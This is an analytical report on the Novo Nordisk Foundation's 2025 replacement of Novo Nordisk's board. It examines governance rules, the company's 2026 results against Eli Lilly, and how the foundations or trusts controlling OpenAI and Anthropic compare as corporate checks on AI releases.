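| All Danish foundation-owned companies, 2000–12 | Sales growth of 4.8% a year, compared with 6.7% elsewhere; large ones more profitable than their peers, small ones less |
| Companies that changed to foundation ownership, matched with similar companies that did not | No significant effect on performance |
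| 52 announcements of changes in foundations' stakes in listed German companies | Shares rose when foundations reduced their stakes, but did not fall significantly when they increased them |

These studies can't show that foundation ownership causes any of the differences, because companies rarely change to or from it. The finding on survival is especially hard to interpret, since a company that nobody can take over tends to last longer as a separate company, whether or not it is well run.

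This evidence would suggest that the Foundation replaces people slowly and tolerates slower growth. For a long time it did replace people slowly, and Novo Nordisk had only five chief executives before Doustdar. Losing seven of eight shareholder-elected directors on one day is very unusual by comparison. The Foundation's stated goal of "regaining the company's growth momentum" also sounds more like an ordinary shareholder's demand than like the slow, steady growth in the Danish data.

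But foundations that dismiss leaders less often on average may still occasionally dismiss many at once. Low turnover could also mean either that foundations are patient or that they put up with poor managers for too long. Thomsen allows for both in his review and does not predict whether foundation-owned companies should do better or worse overall.

Thomsen's funding matters because most of the Danish evidence comes from him and his co-authors. Copenhagen Business School's *Novo Nordisk Foundation Professor of Enterprise Foundations* describes a permanent chair supported by the school and a five-year Foundation grant. The grant also paid for an associate professorship, a PhD position and a postdoctoral position. It was due to run until 2024, so it probably began after he published the 2018 review. He still holds the title, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Steen Thomsen*, and he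 co-owns a firm that advises on ownership.

The terms of the chair guarantee freedom of research, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Novo Nordisk Endowed Chair in Enterprise Foundation Governance*. Thomsen now also directs the school's Center for Enterprise Foundations, which opened in 2026. Its advisory board is made up mostly of foundation executives, though none from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and has no say over the research. Thomsen openly favours the model and ends his review by urging governments to encourage it. But he also reports unflattering results, including the German share prices and the slower growth, which makes the review more credible than his funding alone might suggest.

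### How far apart the two boards should be

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, a 2013 paper by Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School and Thomsen in the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) finance series, introduced a measure that bears directly on Sørensen's two jobs. "Managerial distance" is the degree to which a foundation and its company are run as separate bodies. It is high if the two boards share no members, and low if the same people run both. A stock exchange listing, outside shareholders and charitable purposes also increase it, because they give the foundation and the company different interests.

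Foundation directors don't own the money they manage, so they lack the profit motive that makes most owners watch a company closely. Thomsen suggests that this distance may help them identify with the foundation's aims instead. Someone who did not help make a company's decisions can also judge them more easily.

The events of May 2025 fit this idea well. Novo Nordisk had an independent chair and a mostly independent board, and the Foundation looked at the company's results from outside and asked for a change of leadership. Since November, with Sørensen chairing both boards, the Foundation has been much closer to the company. Thomsen's review also cites research on Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, which found that those with more independent boards tended to perform better.

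The Foundation accepts the principle of an independent chair, which its 2019 policy supported for Novo Nordisk. On 6 November 2025, the Foundation's board approved the current version of its rules, the *Novo Group Governance Principles*. By then it had proposed Sørensen as chair, and the vote was eight days away. The Foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions* gives its reasons for departing from some of the rules.

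| Rule | Position after the November meeting | Published exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Novo Nordisk's shareholder-elected directors are independent | Two of five were | No |
| Novo Nordisk's chair is independent | Sørensen also chairs the Foundation | Yes |
| The Foundation has two representatives on Novo Nordisk's board | Three directors had posts at the Foundation or Novo Holdings | No |
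| The Foundation's chair or vice chair is also chair or vice chair of Novo Holdings | Neither was | Yes |
| Anyone on several of the group's boards serves at neighbouring levels | Sørensen sat at the top and bottom levels but not on Novo Holdings' board between them | Yes |

Even with Dolsten, the new board would have met only the Danish code's target of half, not the Foundation's requirement of a majority. The AGM in March 2026 corrected this. The number of Foundation representatives is less clear, because the Foundation may not count Sørensen as one of its two.

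Under its own rules, the Foundation may make an exception only if it is "strictly necessary" for acting as a responsible, relevant and capable owner. The exception must be temporary, and the board must review it every year. In its published reason for the dual chair, the Foundation found only that the need for a leader with deep experience of the group "currently outweighs the need to ensure arm's length relationship". That ranks one need above the other but doesn't show that the dual chair was strictly necessary.

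The Foundation could have used Sørensen's experience without making him chair. He could have been vice chair under an independent chair, the post intended for one of the Foundation's appointees under the 2019 policy. He could also have kept the ordinary seat the Foundation had planned for him in May. The Foundation may have been unable to find a suitable independent chair in time, but it did not give that as its reason.

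The Novo Nordisk Foundation's governance *FAQ* explains who can hold Sørensen to account. The Foundation's board elects its chair each year by a simple majority, any member can propose someone else, and Sørensen leaves the room when the others discuss his positions. The Foundation counts four of the seven members elected under its articles as independent. These are real safeguards, but Sørensen also chairs the committee that nominates people to the Foundation's board, so he has a say in choosing the colleagues who would have to remove him.

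### Catalent, an earlier case of help from the owner

The Foundation had helped Novo Nordisk compete before without interfering with its board. In late 2024, the Foundation's holding company, Novo Holdings, completed its purchase of Catalent, an American contract manufacturer. Novo Nordisk, which needed more capacity after the Wegovy shortage, acquired three of Catalent's plants.

The purchase was the largest transaction in Novo Holdings' history, according to its annual report. It reduced bonds and cash to 4.5% of the company's investments, a smaller reserve than usual. Novo Holdings spent much of 2025 selling other assets and buying fewer new ones, and by the end of the year bonds and cash had returned to about 10%.

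The Catalent purchase supports the stewardship argument, because few ordinary shareholders would buy an entire manufacturer partly so that a company they own could have three of its plants. It is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice, because Novo Holdings invests in healthcare companies for profit, including contract manufacturers, and it kept the rest of Catalent. When a controlling owner helps supply plants to a listed company, there is also a risk that the company will overpay, and the other shareholders depend on its directors to prevent that.

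The Catalent purchase also complicates Sørensen's complaint that the old board had let the company expand too much. He seems to have meant mainly the workforce, but Novo Holdings, which he then chaired, made its biggest deal ever because it expected demand to keep rising. Kutay and Poulsen, who had posts at Novo Holdings, also sat on the board he was criticising. The Foundation's side had shared the optimism, but only the company's directors lost their seats because of it.

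### Has the Foundation ever held the company back?

With Catalent and again in 2025, the owner pushed Novo Nordisk to compete harder. The clearest example of the owner restraining the company is still the Serono merger, which the Foundation blocked in 2004. But by Jacobsen's account it did so to keep the company Danish, and there is no sign that it was protecting patients or the public from something the company wanted to do.

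The Foundation's ownership policy, governance principles and account of the 2025 changes contain no example of the Foundation making Novo Nordisk give up sales or profit for the public's benefit. This is only weak evidence that it never has, because the leaders of the Foundation and the company meet privately several times a year, and a chair who dropped a plan after one of those meetings would have little reason to announce it.

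The Foundation does have grounds for restraint. In the 2019 policy, it promises to ensure that its companies follow the Novo group's charter, which requires them to keep improving their environmental and social performance as well as their finances. But the charter also requires competitive financial results, and it does not establish whether these or the environmental and social goals take priority when they conflict.

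The Foundation's articles make it harder to formally bar Novo Nordisk from a line of business. The Foundation must ensure that its shares count against any proposal to narrow the range of business that the company's articles allow, unless two-thirds of the Foundation's board and the Danish authorities have approved it. An ordinary majority of the Foundation's board, however, was enough to seek new directors because the old ones were too slow. The Foundation could still press the directors to drop a product without changing the company's articles.

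## Did Novo Nordisk become more competitive after the overhaul?

By the third quarter of 2026, Novo Nordisk's sales were growing again and it had a large lead over Eli Lilly in weight-loss pills, but Lilly's total sales were growing several times as fast. Novo Nordisk's growth came almost entirely from a pill it had developed before the Foundation intervened, so the new board deserves only limited credit.

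### The last weeks of the old board

The seven departing directors, who made up most of the board, were still in office when Novo Nordisk bid against Pfizer for Metsera, an American developer of obesity drugs. Pfizer won the $10 billion contest less than a week before the EGM, according to Bloomberg Law. Attempting such a large acquisition is some evidence against the charge that the old board was passive. Whether losing hurt or helped Novo Nordisk depends on how Metsera's experimental drugs turn out.

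The old board was also in office in early November 2025, when Novo Nordisk announced an agreement with the US government to cut American prices for semaglutide. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, would start covering obesity drugs through a pilot scheme open to most people in its drug plans. The company also expected a three-year exemption from tariffs. It accepted the lower prices in the hope of reaching more patients, and estimated that the agreement would directly reduce its worldwide sales growth in 2026 by a low single-digit percentage.

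### The Wegovy pill

Novo Nordisk launched a once-daily Wegovy pill in the United States in January 2026. *Commercial execution*, a section of the company's annual report, puts average weight loss at 16.6% for the pill and 20.7% for a new, higher dose of the injection. The pill is weaker, but it suits people who dislike needles, and when it launched, no rival GLP-1 tablet was approved for weight loss.

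Americans took up the Wegovy pill quickly. In the week ending 17 April, they filled about 475,000 Wegovy prescriptions, more than 200,000 of them for the pill, according to Novo Nordisk's *Financial report for the period 1 January 2026 to 31 March 2026* (2026). That leaves at most 275,000 for the injection, compared with roughly 270,000 a week in October 2025, so the pill accounted for nearly all the growth in Wegovy prescriptions over those six months. The pill doesn't seem to have reduced use of the injection, although injection use might have grown without the pill.

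Boursorama's *Novo Nordisk relève ses objectifs annuels* (2026) reports that the pill brought in DKK 5.39 billion in the third quarter, 53% more than in the second. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) reports that DKK 1.22 billion of this came from outside the United States, after launches in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Germany. If all the second-quarter sales were American, US sales grew by about 18%, and the new countries supplied about two-thirds of the total increase. Novo Nordisk has since launched the pill in Mexico, Spain, France and Poland, and it plans to sell it in more than 20 markets in 2027.

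### Why adjusted and reported profit differ

Novo Nordisk usually gives its growth at constant exchange rates, which means it converts this year's foreign sales into kroner at last year's rates. Suppose it sells $100 million of a drug in both years, while the dollar falls from 7.00 to 6.50 kroner. Its reported sales fall from DKK 700 million to DKK 650 million, but its growth at constant exchange rates is zero.

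In February, Novo Nordisk also began basing its forecasts on "adjusted" sales and profit, which leave out large one-off items (Novo Nordisk, 2026). The largest involves 340B, a US programme that requires drugmakers to give discounts to hospitals and clinics serving many poor patients. The company had set money aside for rebates it might owe under the programme, and in the first quarter of 2026 it reversed $4.2 billion of these provisions. The reversal increased reported sales but did not reflect any additional medicine sold. At constant exchange rates, reported sales rose by 32% that quarter, while adjusted sales fell by 4% (Novo Nordisk, 2026).

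The gap is smaller for the full year, but it still turns a fall in profit into a rise. The midpoint of the February forecast was a 9% fall in adjusted operating profit, equivalent to an 11% rise in reported operating profit.

Adjusted profit also leaves out major impairments, which are reductions in the recorded value of assets that a company now expects to be worth less. These explain most of the difference between adjusted and reported operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. According to Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum* (2026), the company wrote off DKK 4.6 billion on ziltivekimab, an experimental heart drug, and DKK 4.1 billion on reducing its factory network. Adjusted operating profit rose by 27% to DKK 31.7 billion, but reported operating profit fell by 9% to DKK 23.0 billion. Net profit fell by 16% in kroner to DKK 16.7 billion, according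 to dpa-AFX's *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (2026).

Even the 27% rise in adjusted profit is misleading. The company left the restructuring cost of DKK 9 billion in its figure for the third quarter of 2025, but took impairments out of the 2026 figure. Without the restructuring cost, adjusted operating profit would have fallen by about 8% at constant exchange rates, or 3% in kroner. So the company was earning slightly less from its normal business than a year earlier, even after cutting thousands of jobs. It had always intended to spend the savings on research and sales, so the lower profit doesn't mean that the cuts failed.

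### One forecast and three increases

Novo Nordisk repeatedly lowered its forecasts in 2025, then started 2026 with a very low forecast and raised it three times. Each range in the table applies to both adjusted sales and adjusted operating profit, at constant exchange rates.

| Date in 2026 | Forecast growth for the year | Midpoint | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | −13% to −5% | −9% | First forecast |
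| 6 May | −12% to −4% | −8% | The pill sold better than expected |
| 4 August | −6% to 0% | −3% | Adjusted sales rose by 7% in the second quarter |
| 4 November | −2% to +2% | 0% | Higher expected sales of GLP-1 drugs |

The first forecast was low because the company expected lower American prices, stronger competition and less coverage of obesity drugs by Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. Semaglutide was also losing patent protection in some countries. Morningstar names India, Canada and Brazil, where other companies can now sell cheaper copies.

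A new chief executive and board have an obvious reason to start with a forecast the company can beat, so the three increases in the forecast are weaker evidence than the actual results. But adjusted operating profit also beat analysts' average forecast in the second quarter, at DKK 33.4 billion against DKK 28.7 billion, according to Euronext's *novo outlook hike falls flat wegovy pill sales fail impress*. In the third quarter it beat a similar forecast by about DKK 3 billion. Novo Nordisk (2026) attributed part of the second quarter's sales growth to favourable adjustments to American rebates, so some of that quarter's surprise had little to do with selling more medicine.

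Even in the November forecast, sales are roughly flat for the year. In 2025, when the Foundation thought the company was reacting too slowly, sales grew by 10% at constant exchange rates. The comparison is harsh because the new board inherited the price cuts and patent expiries, but it shows that Novo Nordisk has done well in 2026 only relative to its low forecast from February.

### The same quarter at Eli Lilly

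The next table compares Novo Nordisk's and Eli Lilly's results for the third quarter of 2026. Lilly's figures come from Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026). The kroner equivalents use a rate of about DKK 6.68 to the dollar, which is implied by Morningstar's conversion of the Wegovy pill's sales. Growth is in each company's own currency, except for growth in Novo Nordisk's obesity sales, which is at constant exchange rates.

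| | Novo Nordisk | Eli Lilly |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | DKK 79.2 billion, up 6% | $24.4 billion (DKK 163 billion), up 39% |
| Drugs sold for obesity | DKK 26.2 billion, up 22% | Zepbound: $5.35 billion (DKK 36 billion), up 49% |
| Mounjaro | | $10.72 billion (DKK 72 billion), up 65% |
| New weight-loss pill | Wegovy pill: DKK 5.39 billion | Foundayo: $184 million (DKK 1.2 billion) |

Lilly's revenue included about $900 million of benefits such as milestone payments and rebate adjustments, but it would still have grown by about a third without them. Its two tirzepatide drugs now bring in more revenue than all of Novo Nordisk's products combined. A year earlier, they brought in about DKK 64 billion, while Novo Nordisk's total sales were about DKK 75 billion.

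Lilly's own prices fell by 15% on average, partly because Mounjaro joined China's national list of reimbursed drugs, but its sales volume rose by 53%. Lower prices therefore don't explain why Lilly grew so much faster than Novo Nordisk.

Pills are the main exception to Lilly's lead. Lilly's pill, Foundayo, reached the market after the Wegovy pill, and its worldwide sales in the quarter only about equalled the Wegovy pill's sales outside the United States. Novo Nordisk's lead in pills may shrink, because Foundayo's quarterly sales are still growing quickly from almost nothing and analysts quoted by Euronext in August expected Lilly to step up its marketing.

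Novo Nordisk also says that Wegovy, counting the injection and the pill together, accounts for more than half of the American patients starting a branded obesity drug. This is the best evidence that the company has become more competitive, since new patients determine much of a drug's later sales. But the figure comes from Novo Nordisk itself and includes patients who chose the pill when it had little or no competition. Morningstar reports that Lilly's drug has been taking market share from Novo Nordisk among injections.

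Novo Nordisk's next competing drug is CagriSema, which it plans to launch in the United States in early 2027 if regulators approve it. At a lower dose than in the company's first large trial, the drug produced a weight loss of 21% after 68 weeks. In people with both diabetes and obesity, the same dose produced a loss of 12.4% after 60 weeks, compared with 9.1% for tirzepatide. But the tirzepatide patients took only 5 mg, while the lower of the two doses in Lilly's comparison with Wegovy was 10 mg. Lilly has also reported a positive result for its own next drug, retatrutide, against Ozempic in people with diabetes.

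### The share prices

Investors preferred Lilly to Novo Nordisk in 2026. Lilly's shares rose by nearly 20% from the start of the year to 29 October, while Novo Nordisk's New York shares fell by 26%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Eli Lilly CEO Cites Growth Beyond Weight Loss In Oncology, Immunology* (2026). Lilly's shares were around a record high, so they had also risen since the Foundation's announcement on 21 October 2025.

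Novo Nordisk's B shares have probably fallen by more than 7% in Copenhagen since the overhaul was announced on 21 October. They dropped by about 5% in the first few days. The 51% fall that Reuters reported a few days before the EGM implies a price of roughly DKK 305, and Novo Holdings' valuation of its stake implies about DKK 325 at the end of 2025. The shares closed at DKK 270.15 just before the third-quarter results and rose by 4.5% on the news to about DKK 282, about 7% below their price just before the EGM.

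This is a poor result for an overhaul meant to restore growth, but a share price reflects much more than the quality of the board. The February forecast included bad news about prices, which the new directors had not negotiated. In August the shares fell even though the company had raised its forecast. Barclays, quoted by Euronext, attributed the fall to slightly weak pill sales, a CagriSema trial and short-term investors' positions.

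### Who made the decisions?

Drugs take years to develop, so a board often benefits from its predecessors' decisions. The table gives the dates of the main decisions behind the company's performance in 2026. "New chief executive" means Doustdar.

| Development | When the company made the main decision | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Wegovy pill | Before May 2025, very probably | The trials, regulatory review and production all had to come before a January 2026 launch |
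| Higher-dose Wegovy | Before May 2025, very probably | Late-stage trials had finished by the 2025 annual report |
| Recent CagriSema trials | Under the old board | Patients had to start by mid-July 2025 for the 68-week result and mid-September for the 60-week result |
| Savings from job cuts | Under the old board and the new chief executive | Announced in September 2025 |
| Price cuts and Medicare coverage | Under the old board and the new chief executive | Announced in early November 2025 |
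| Pill launches outside the United States | Mixed | The launches came under the new board, but preparation probably began earlier |
| Smaller factory network | Under the new board, probably | Impairment in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Change of finance chief | Under the new board | Announced in November 2026 |

The pill was the main source of growth. It brought in DKK 5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while total obesity sales rose by about DKK 5.1 billion from a year earlier, so sales of the other obesity products fell slightly. The pill's sales also exceeded the increase in the company's total sales. It launched at most 11 weeks after the EGM, which is too little time to develop a drug, test it and win approval for it.

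Novo Nordisk had learned from the shortage of injectable Wegovy that a company can launch a good drug badly. The pill had a much better start, and the company sold it directly to patients through NovoCare and worked with telehealth companies. Doustdar's management deserves some of the credit, as does the Foundation, because it had pressed for a new chief executive in May. However, NovoCare had opened two months earlier, under Jørgensen. The new board supervised the launch, but its contribution is hard to separate from management's.

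The clearest sign of the new board's influence came almost a year after the EGM. On 4 November 2026, the company announced that Karsten Munk Knudsen, its finance chief since 2018, would leave at the end of the year after 27 years with the company. Luigi La Corte, finance chief of the skincare company Galderma, will replace him. Boursorama reports that Knudsen is leaving by mutual agreement, which is also how the company described Jørgensen's departure. Hiring an outsider may change how the company spends its money, but it can't explain results from before he arrived.

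The DKK 4.1 billion impairment on factories somewhat supports Sørensen's complaint that the old board let the company expand too much. The old directors could reply that the company expanded after a severe shortage, when building too little seemed the greater danger.

### Did the board need replacing so quickly?

The Foundation had argued that it could not wait for the AGM in March 2026. Its case therefore depends on whether the new board did anything in the 132 days between the EGM and the AGM that the old board would have done worse or later. In that period Novo Nordisk launched the pill and published its February forecast. The company did not identify in its announcements any decision that the old directors had blocked or delayed.

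The 2026 results are therefore consistent with the Foundation's claim but don't support it, because they would probably have been much the same if the old board had stayed until March. The case for changing the chief executive in May is stronger, because Doustdar began cutting costs within weeks of taking over and ran the pill's launch. Still, nobody can know what Jørgensen would have done with the same pill.

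Board papers could show more clearly than sales figures whether the overhaul made Novo Nordisk more competitive. The Foundation's claim would be much more convincing if the papers showed that the old directors had rejected a plan for pricing, supply or direct sales, and that the new board approved it before March and it then attracted patients. The claim would be much weaker if the old board had already approved the pill's launch plan and the new board left it unchanged.

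The new board's own choices will take longer to judge. In September 2026, for example, the company started a late-stage trial of zenagamtide, another experimental obesity drug in tablet form, and investors won't know for years whether that was wise. CagriSema will be an earlier test of how well the company sells a drug under this board, although the old board funded most of the research. Novo Nordisk has no head start in injections, so if it starts winning back patients from Zepbound there, that will be stronger evidence that the new directors made it more competitive.

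## How do the bodies that control OpenAI and Anthropic compare with the Novo Nordisk Foundation?

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced directors because it wanted the company to compete harder. The AI developers OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) each have a control body too, a foundation or trust that can choose a company's directors and has a duty to a purpose other than shareholders' profit. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elects most of Anthropic's board. Supporters hope these bodies would slow a company down if its AI became too dangerous.

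OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. According to a guide to the two companies' governance by the blogger jeanne-s (2026), only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce this duty, and they usually have a financial reason not to. A control body can replace directors without going to court.

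### OpenAI: a foundation with a 26% stake

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a subsidiary for investors in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit with almost no control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee nonprofits in their states, negotiated concessions, and OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025.

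The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of shares, Class N, under a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the company. As long as the foundation holds these shares, its board alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Only that board can decide to give up the shares. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, lists the same powers over directors among the Delaware attorney general's conditions.

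The OpenAI Foundation also owns 26% of the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a warrant that would give the foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation share a written mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, lists this duty as an improvement on the original proposal, under which directors would at best have balanced the mission against shareholders' interests.

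The OpenAI Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can require changes to the company's safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Ordinarily, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

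Nobody outside the OpenAI Foundation elects its board. Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*, a summary of a paper with the same title, calls the people who run bodies like this "self-appointed". Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they get the same information as the company's directors. But Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

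OpenAI has made two partial exceptions to this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, as Sørensen did at Novo Nordisk from May 2025.

According to jeanne-s, the attorneys general also have the right to meet OpenAI's leaders regularly, hire experts at OpenAI's expense, and receive 21 days' notice of major changes to the nonprofit's rights. OpenAI must publish progress reports as well. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviewed OpenAI's compliance with the agreements, expected the first report soon.

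### Anthropic: a trust with no money at stake

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its prospectus describes five classes of shares, and the Trust holds the only share in Class T. That share has no economic rights, and the trustees cannot sell it. It lets them elect and remove certain directors, but they generally cannot vote on other matters.

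The Trust's power over Anthropic's board grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. According to Anthropic, the trustees' appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis.

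The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Trust elects four of the board's members, who now number seven, but this majority depends on a seat the Trust doesn't fully control. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trustees elect three directors directly but can appoint or remove the fourth only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Head Topics is repackaging another outlet's story, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the commentator thezvi, also found that one of the Trust's seats comes with complications.

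Anthropic's other centre of power is its seven co-founders, who together hold one Class F share. That share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three remaining directors. Co-founder and president Daniela Amodei also sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The exemption allows a founder to help decide on the Trust's fourth director.

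The holdings of Anthropic's founders listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, including some options, add up to about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, worth about $141 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth.

Anthropic says the Trust's existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Its founders helped select the first trustees. The Trust is designed to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and recent additions include a specialist in law and international affairs and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. In thezvi's view, the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

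The Trust selects directors to help Anthropic balance financial success with its stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI in humanity's long-term interest. It also advises the board and management. Much less is public about what the company must tell the trustees. *The Filing*, an anonymous blog post on thesythesis.ai, claims that the trustees can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. That would be a useful right, but an anonymous post is weak evidence that it exists.

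Before the listing, it was hard to tell who could abolish the Trust arrangement. Anthropic had written that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a tentative reading of the company's charter, found a clause under which the Trust's shares would last until the Trust itself decided otherwise, and could not fully reconcile that clause with another.

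According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together have been able to overrule the Trust since the listing. The employees would vote using another special class of shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Both special classes end once enough founders have left. The Trust would then have much more influence, but a later group of trustees would exercise it.

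### The three bodies side by side

| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors it can choose | All those whom shareholders elect, through Novo Holdings' votes | All | Three of seven alone, and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent |
| Economic stake | 28% | 26%, plus a warrant | None |
| Written purpose | A stable basis for its companies, then research and other causes | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Helping Anthropic balance profit with the long-term benefit of humanity |
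| Who picks its members | Its own board, apart from employee members | Its own board | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Who can change the arrangement | Its own board, with the consent of the Danish foundation authority and within strict limits | Its own board can give up control; the attorneys general must have notice of major changes | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |
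| Sources of information | Shared directors and private meetings between leaders | Shared directors and a non-voting observer | Its advisory role; possibly outside reviews of risk reports |
| Express veto over a release | None over drug launches | Yes, through its safety committee | None in the prospectus's account of its powers |
| Express veto over a training run | Not applicable | Not expressly | None in the prospectus's account of its powers |

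The OpenAI Foundation looks most like the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Each owns slightly more than a quarter of a company, can appoint that company's board, and uses its wealth for charitable work. If OpenAI delays a valuable model, the OpenAI Foundation bears 26 cents of every dollar the company loses in value. The foundation also holds a warrant that pays out only if the shares rise more than tenfold, which strengthens its interest in growth.

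The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first written purpose is mostly consistent with its financial interest, since it exists partly to keep its companies strong. OpenAI's mission, however, could require holding back a product that would make the OpenAI Foundation richer, and the foundation's directors would then have to accept less money for its charitable work.

The OpenAI Foundation's control also doesn't depend on the size of its financial stake. The Danish foundation's A shares carry votes and make up most of its financial stake, whereas OpenAI's Class N shares alone are enough to control the board. Under the memorandum's terms, the OpenAI Foundation could sell part of its 26%, or let new investors dilute it, and still appoint every director.

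The Trust has no financial reason to object if Anthropic delays a model, but it has less power over Anthropic than either foundation has over its company. Novo Holdings replaced most of Novo Nordisk's shareholder-elected directors at a single meeting, and the OpenAI Foundation could replace a whole board. The trustees could replace only three directors on their own. If the founders' three directors opposed them, the outcome would depend on the seventh director, whom the trustees could not remove without the nominating committee's consent.

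Managerial distance, Thomsen's measure of separateness, gives almost the opposite ranking. The trustees are a separate group with no stake in Anthropic, while the OpenAI Foundation shares many directors with OpenAI. The Trust can therefore judge Anthropic more independently than the Foundation can judge OpenAI, but it doesn't necessarily know more about what is happening inside the company.

### Choosing directors is different from having a veto

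A veto is a right to block one specific act. A body that can only choose directors has to stop a release indirectly:

1. It has to learn about the danger in time.
2. It has to persuade the directors, or replace enough of them to change the majority.
3. The directors have to instruct the chief executive, or find a new one.

The company could release the model while its board was being replaced. Novo Nordisk took 24 days to change its board after calling a shareholder meeting, even though the old directors left voluntarily.

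The Danish foundation and the Trust both have to act through company directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust's disclosed powers do not include dismissing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Danish foundation could not dismiss Jørgensen either, but it had enough influence over the directors to bring about his departure.

In announcing Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". That is accurate if a check includes choosing and advising the people in charge, but it is not a veto. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave release decisions to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, currently consisting of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell,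 a former White House official, but a committee of company directors does not give the trustees a veto.

The OpenAI Foundation can veto releases through its safety committee without replacing anyone. This express power does not extend to training runs, in which a developer creates or improves a model. The committee can also require changes to safety procedures, which might let it interrupt training, depending on how broadly it could interpret its authority. An explicit right to stop a training run would be much clearer, but neither AI company's control body appears to have one.

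### Two published comparisons with Danish foundations

The paper that Altiorem summarises is named after the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the business in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. Unilever's shares soon lost almost $10 billion in value, several American states sold their investments, and Unilever eventually gave the partner permanent rights to the business in Israel. The paper concludes that the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted.

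"Ben & Jerry's risk" is the danger that something like what happened at Ben & Jerry's will happen at another company whose controllers investors cannot remove. The paper finds this risk at OpenAI and concludes that investors should not be reassured by the examples of Novo Nordisk and the American chocolate maker Hershey, which also have self-appointed controllers. The paper's reason is that the bodies controlling those two companies exist to make money for their beneficiaries, so they want much the same as investors. OpenAI's controllers have a mission that may require them to sacrifice profit.

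The paper is right that the conflict is much sharper at OpenAI, but it makes the Novo Nordisk Foundation's purpose sound simpler than it is. The Foundation's articles put the companies' stability first and rule out selling the A shares, even at a very good price. The Foundation can therefore disagree with other shareholders about what is good for Novo Nordisk, though it has rarely had to choose between the company's success and its own mission.

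The paper also cites OpenAI's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023, which it attributes to safety concerns. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review instead found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. This makes the episode weaker evidence that OpenAI's controllers will sacrifice profits for safety.

The paper favors Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of investors could end it through what the paper calls a "kill switch", but it appeared before Anthropic published its prospectus. If thezvi is right about the new structure, the people who can overrule the Trust are now mainly insiders, and outside investors have less protection than the paper assumed. The paper judges these arrangements largely by what they could cost investors. Someone who wants a control body to stop a dangerous product might see the kill switch as a weakness.

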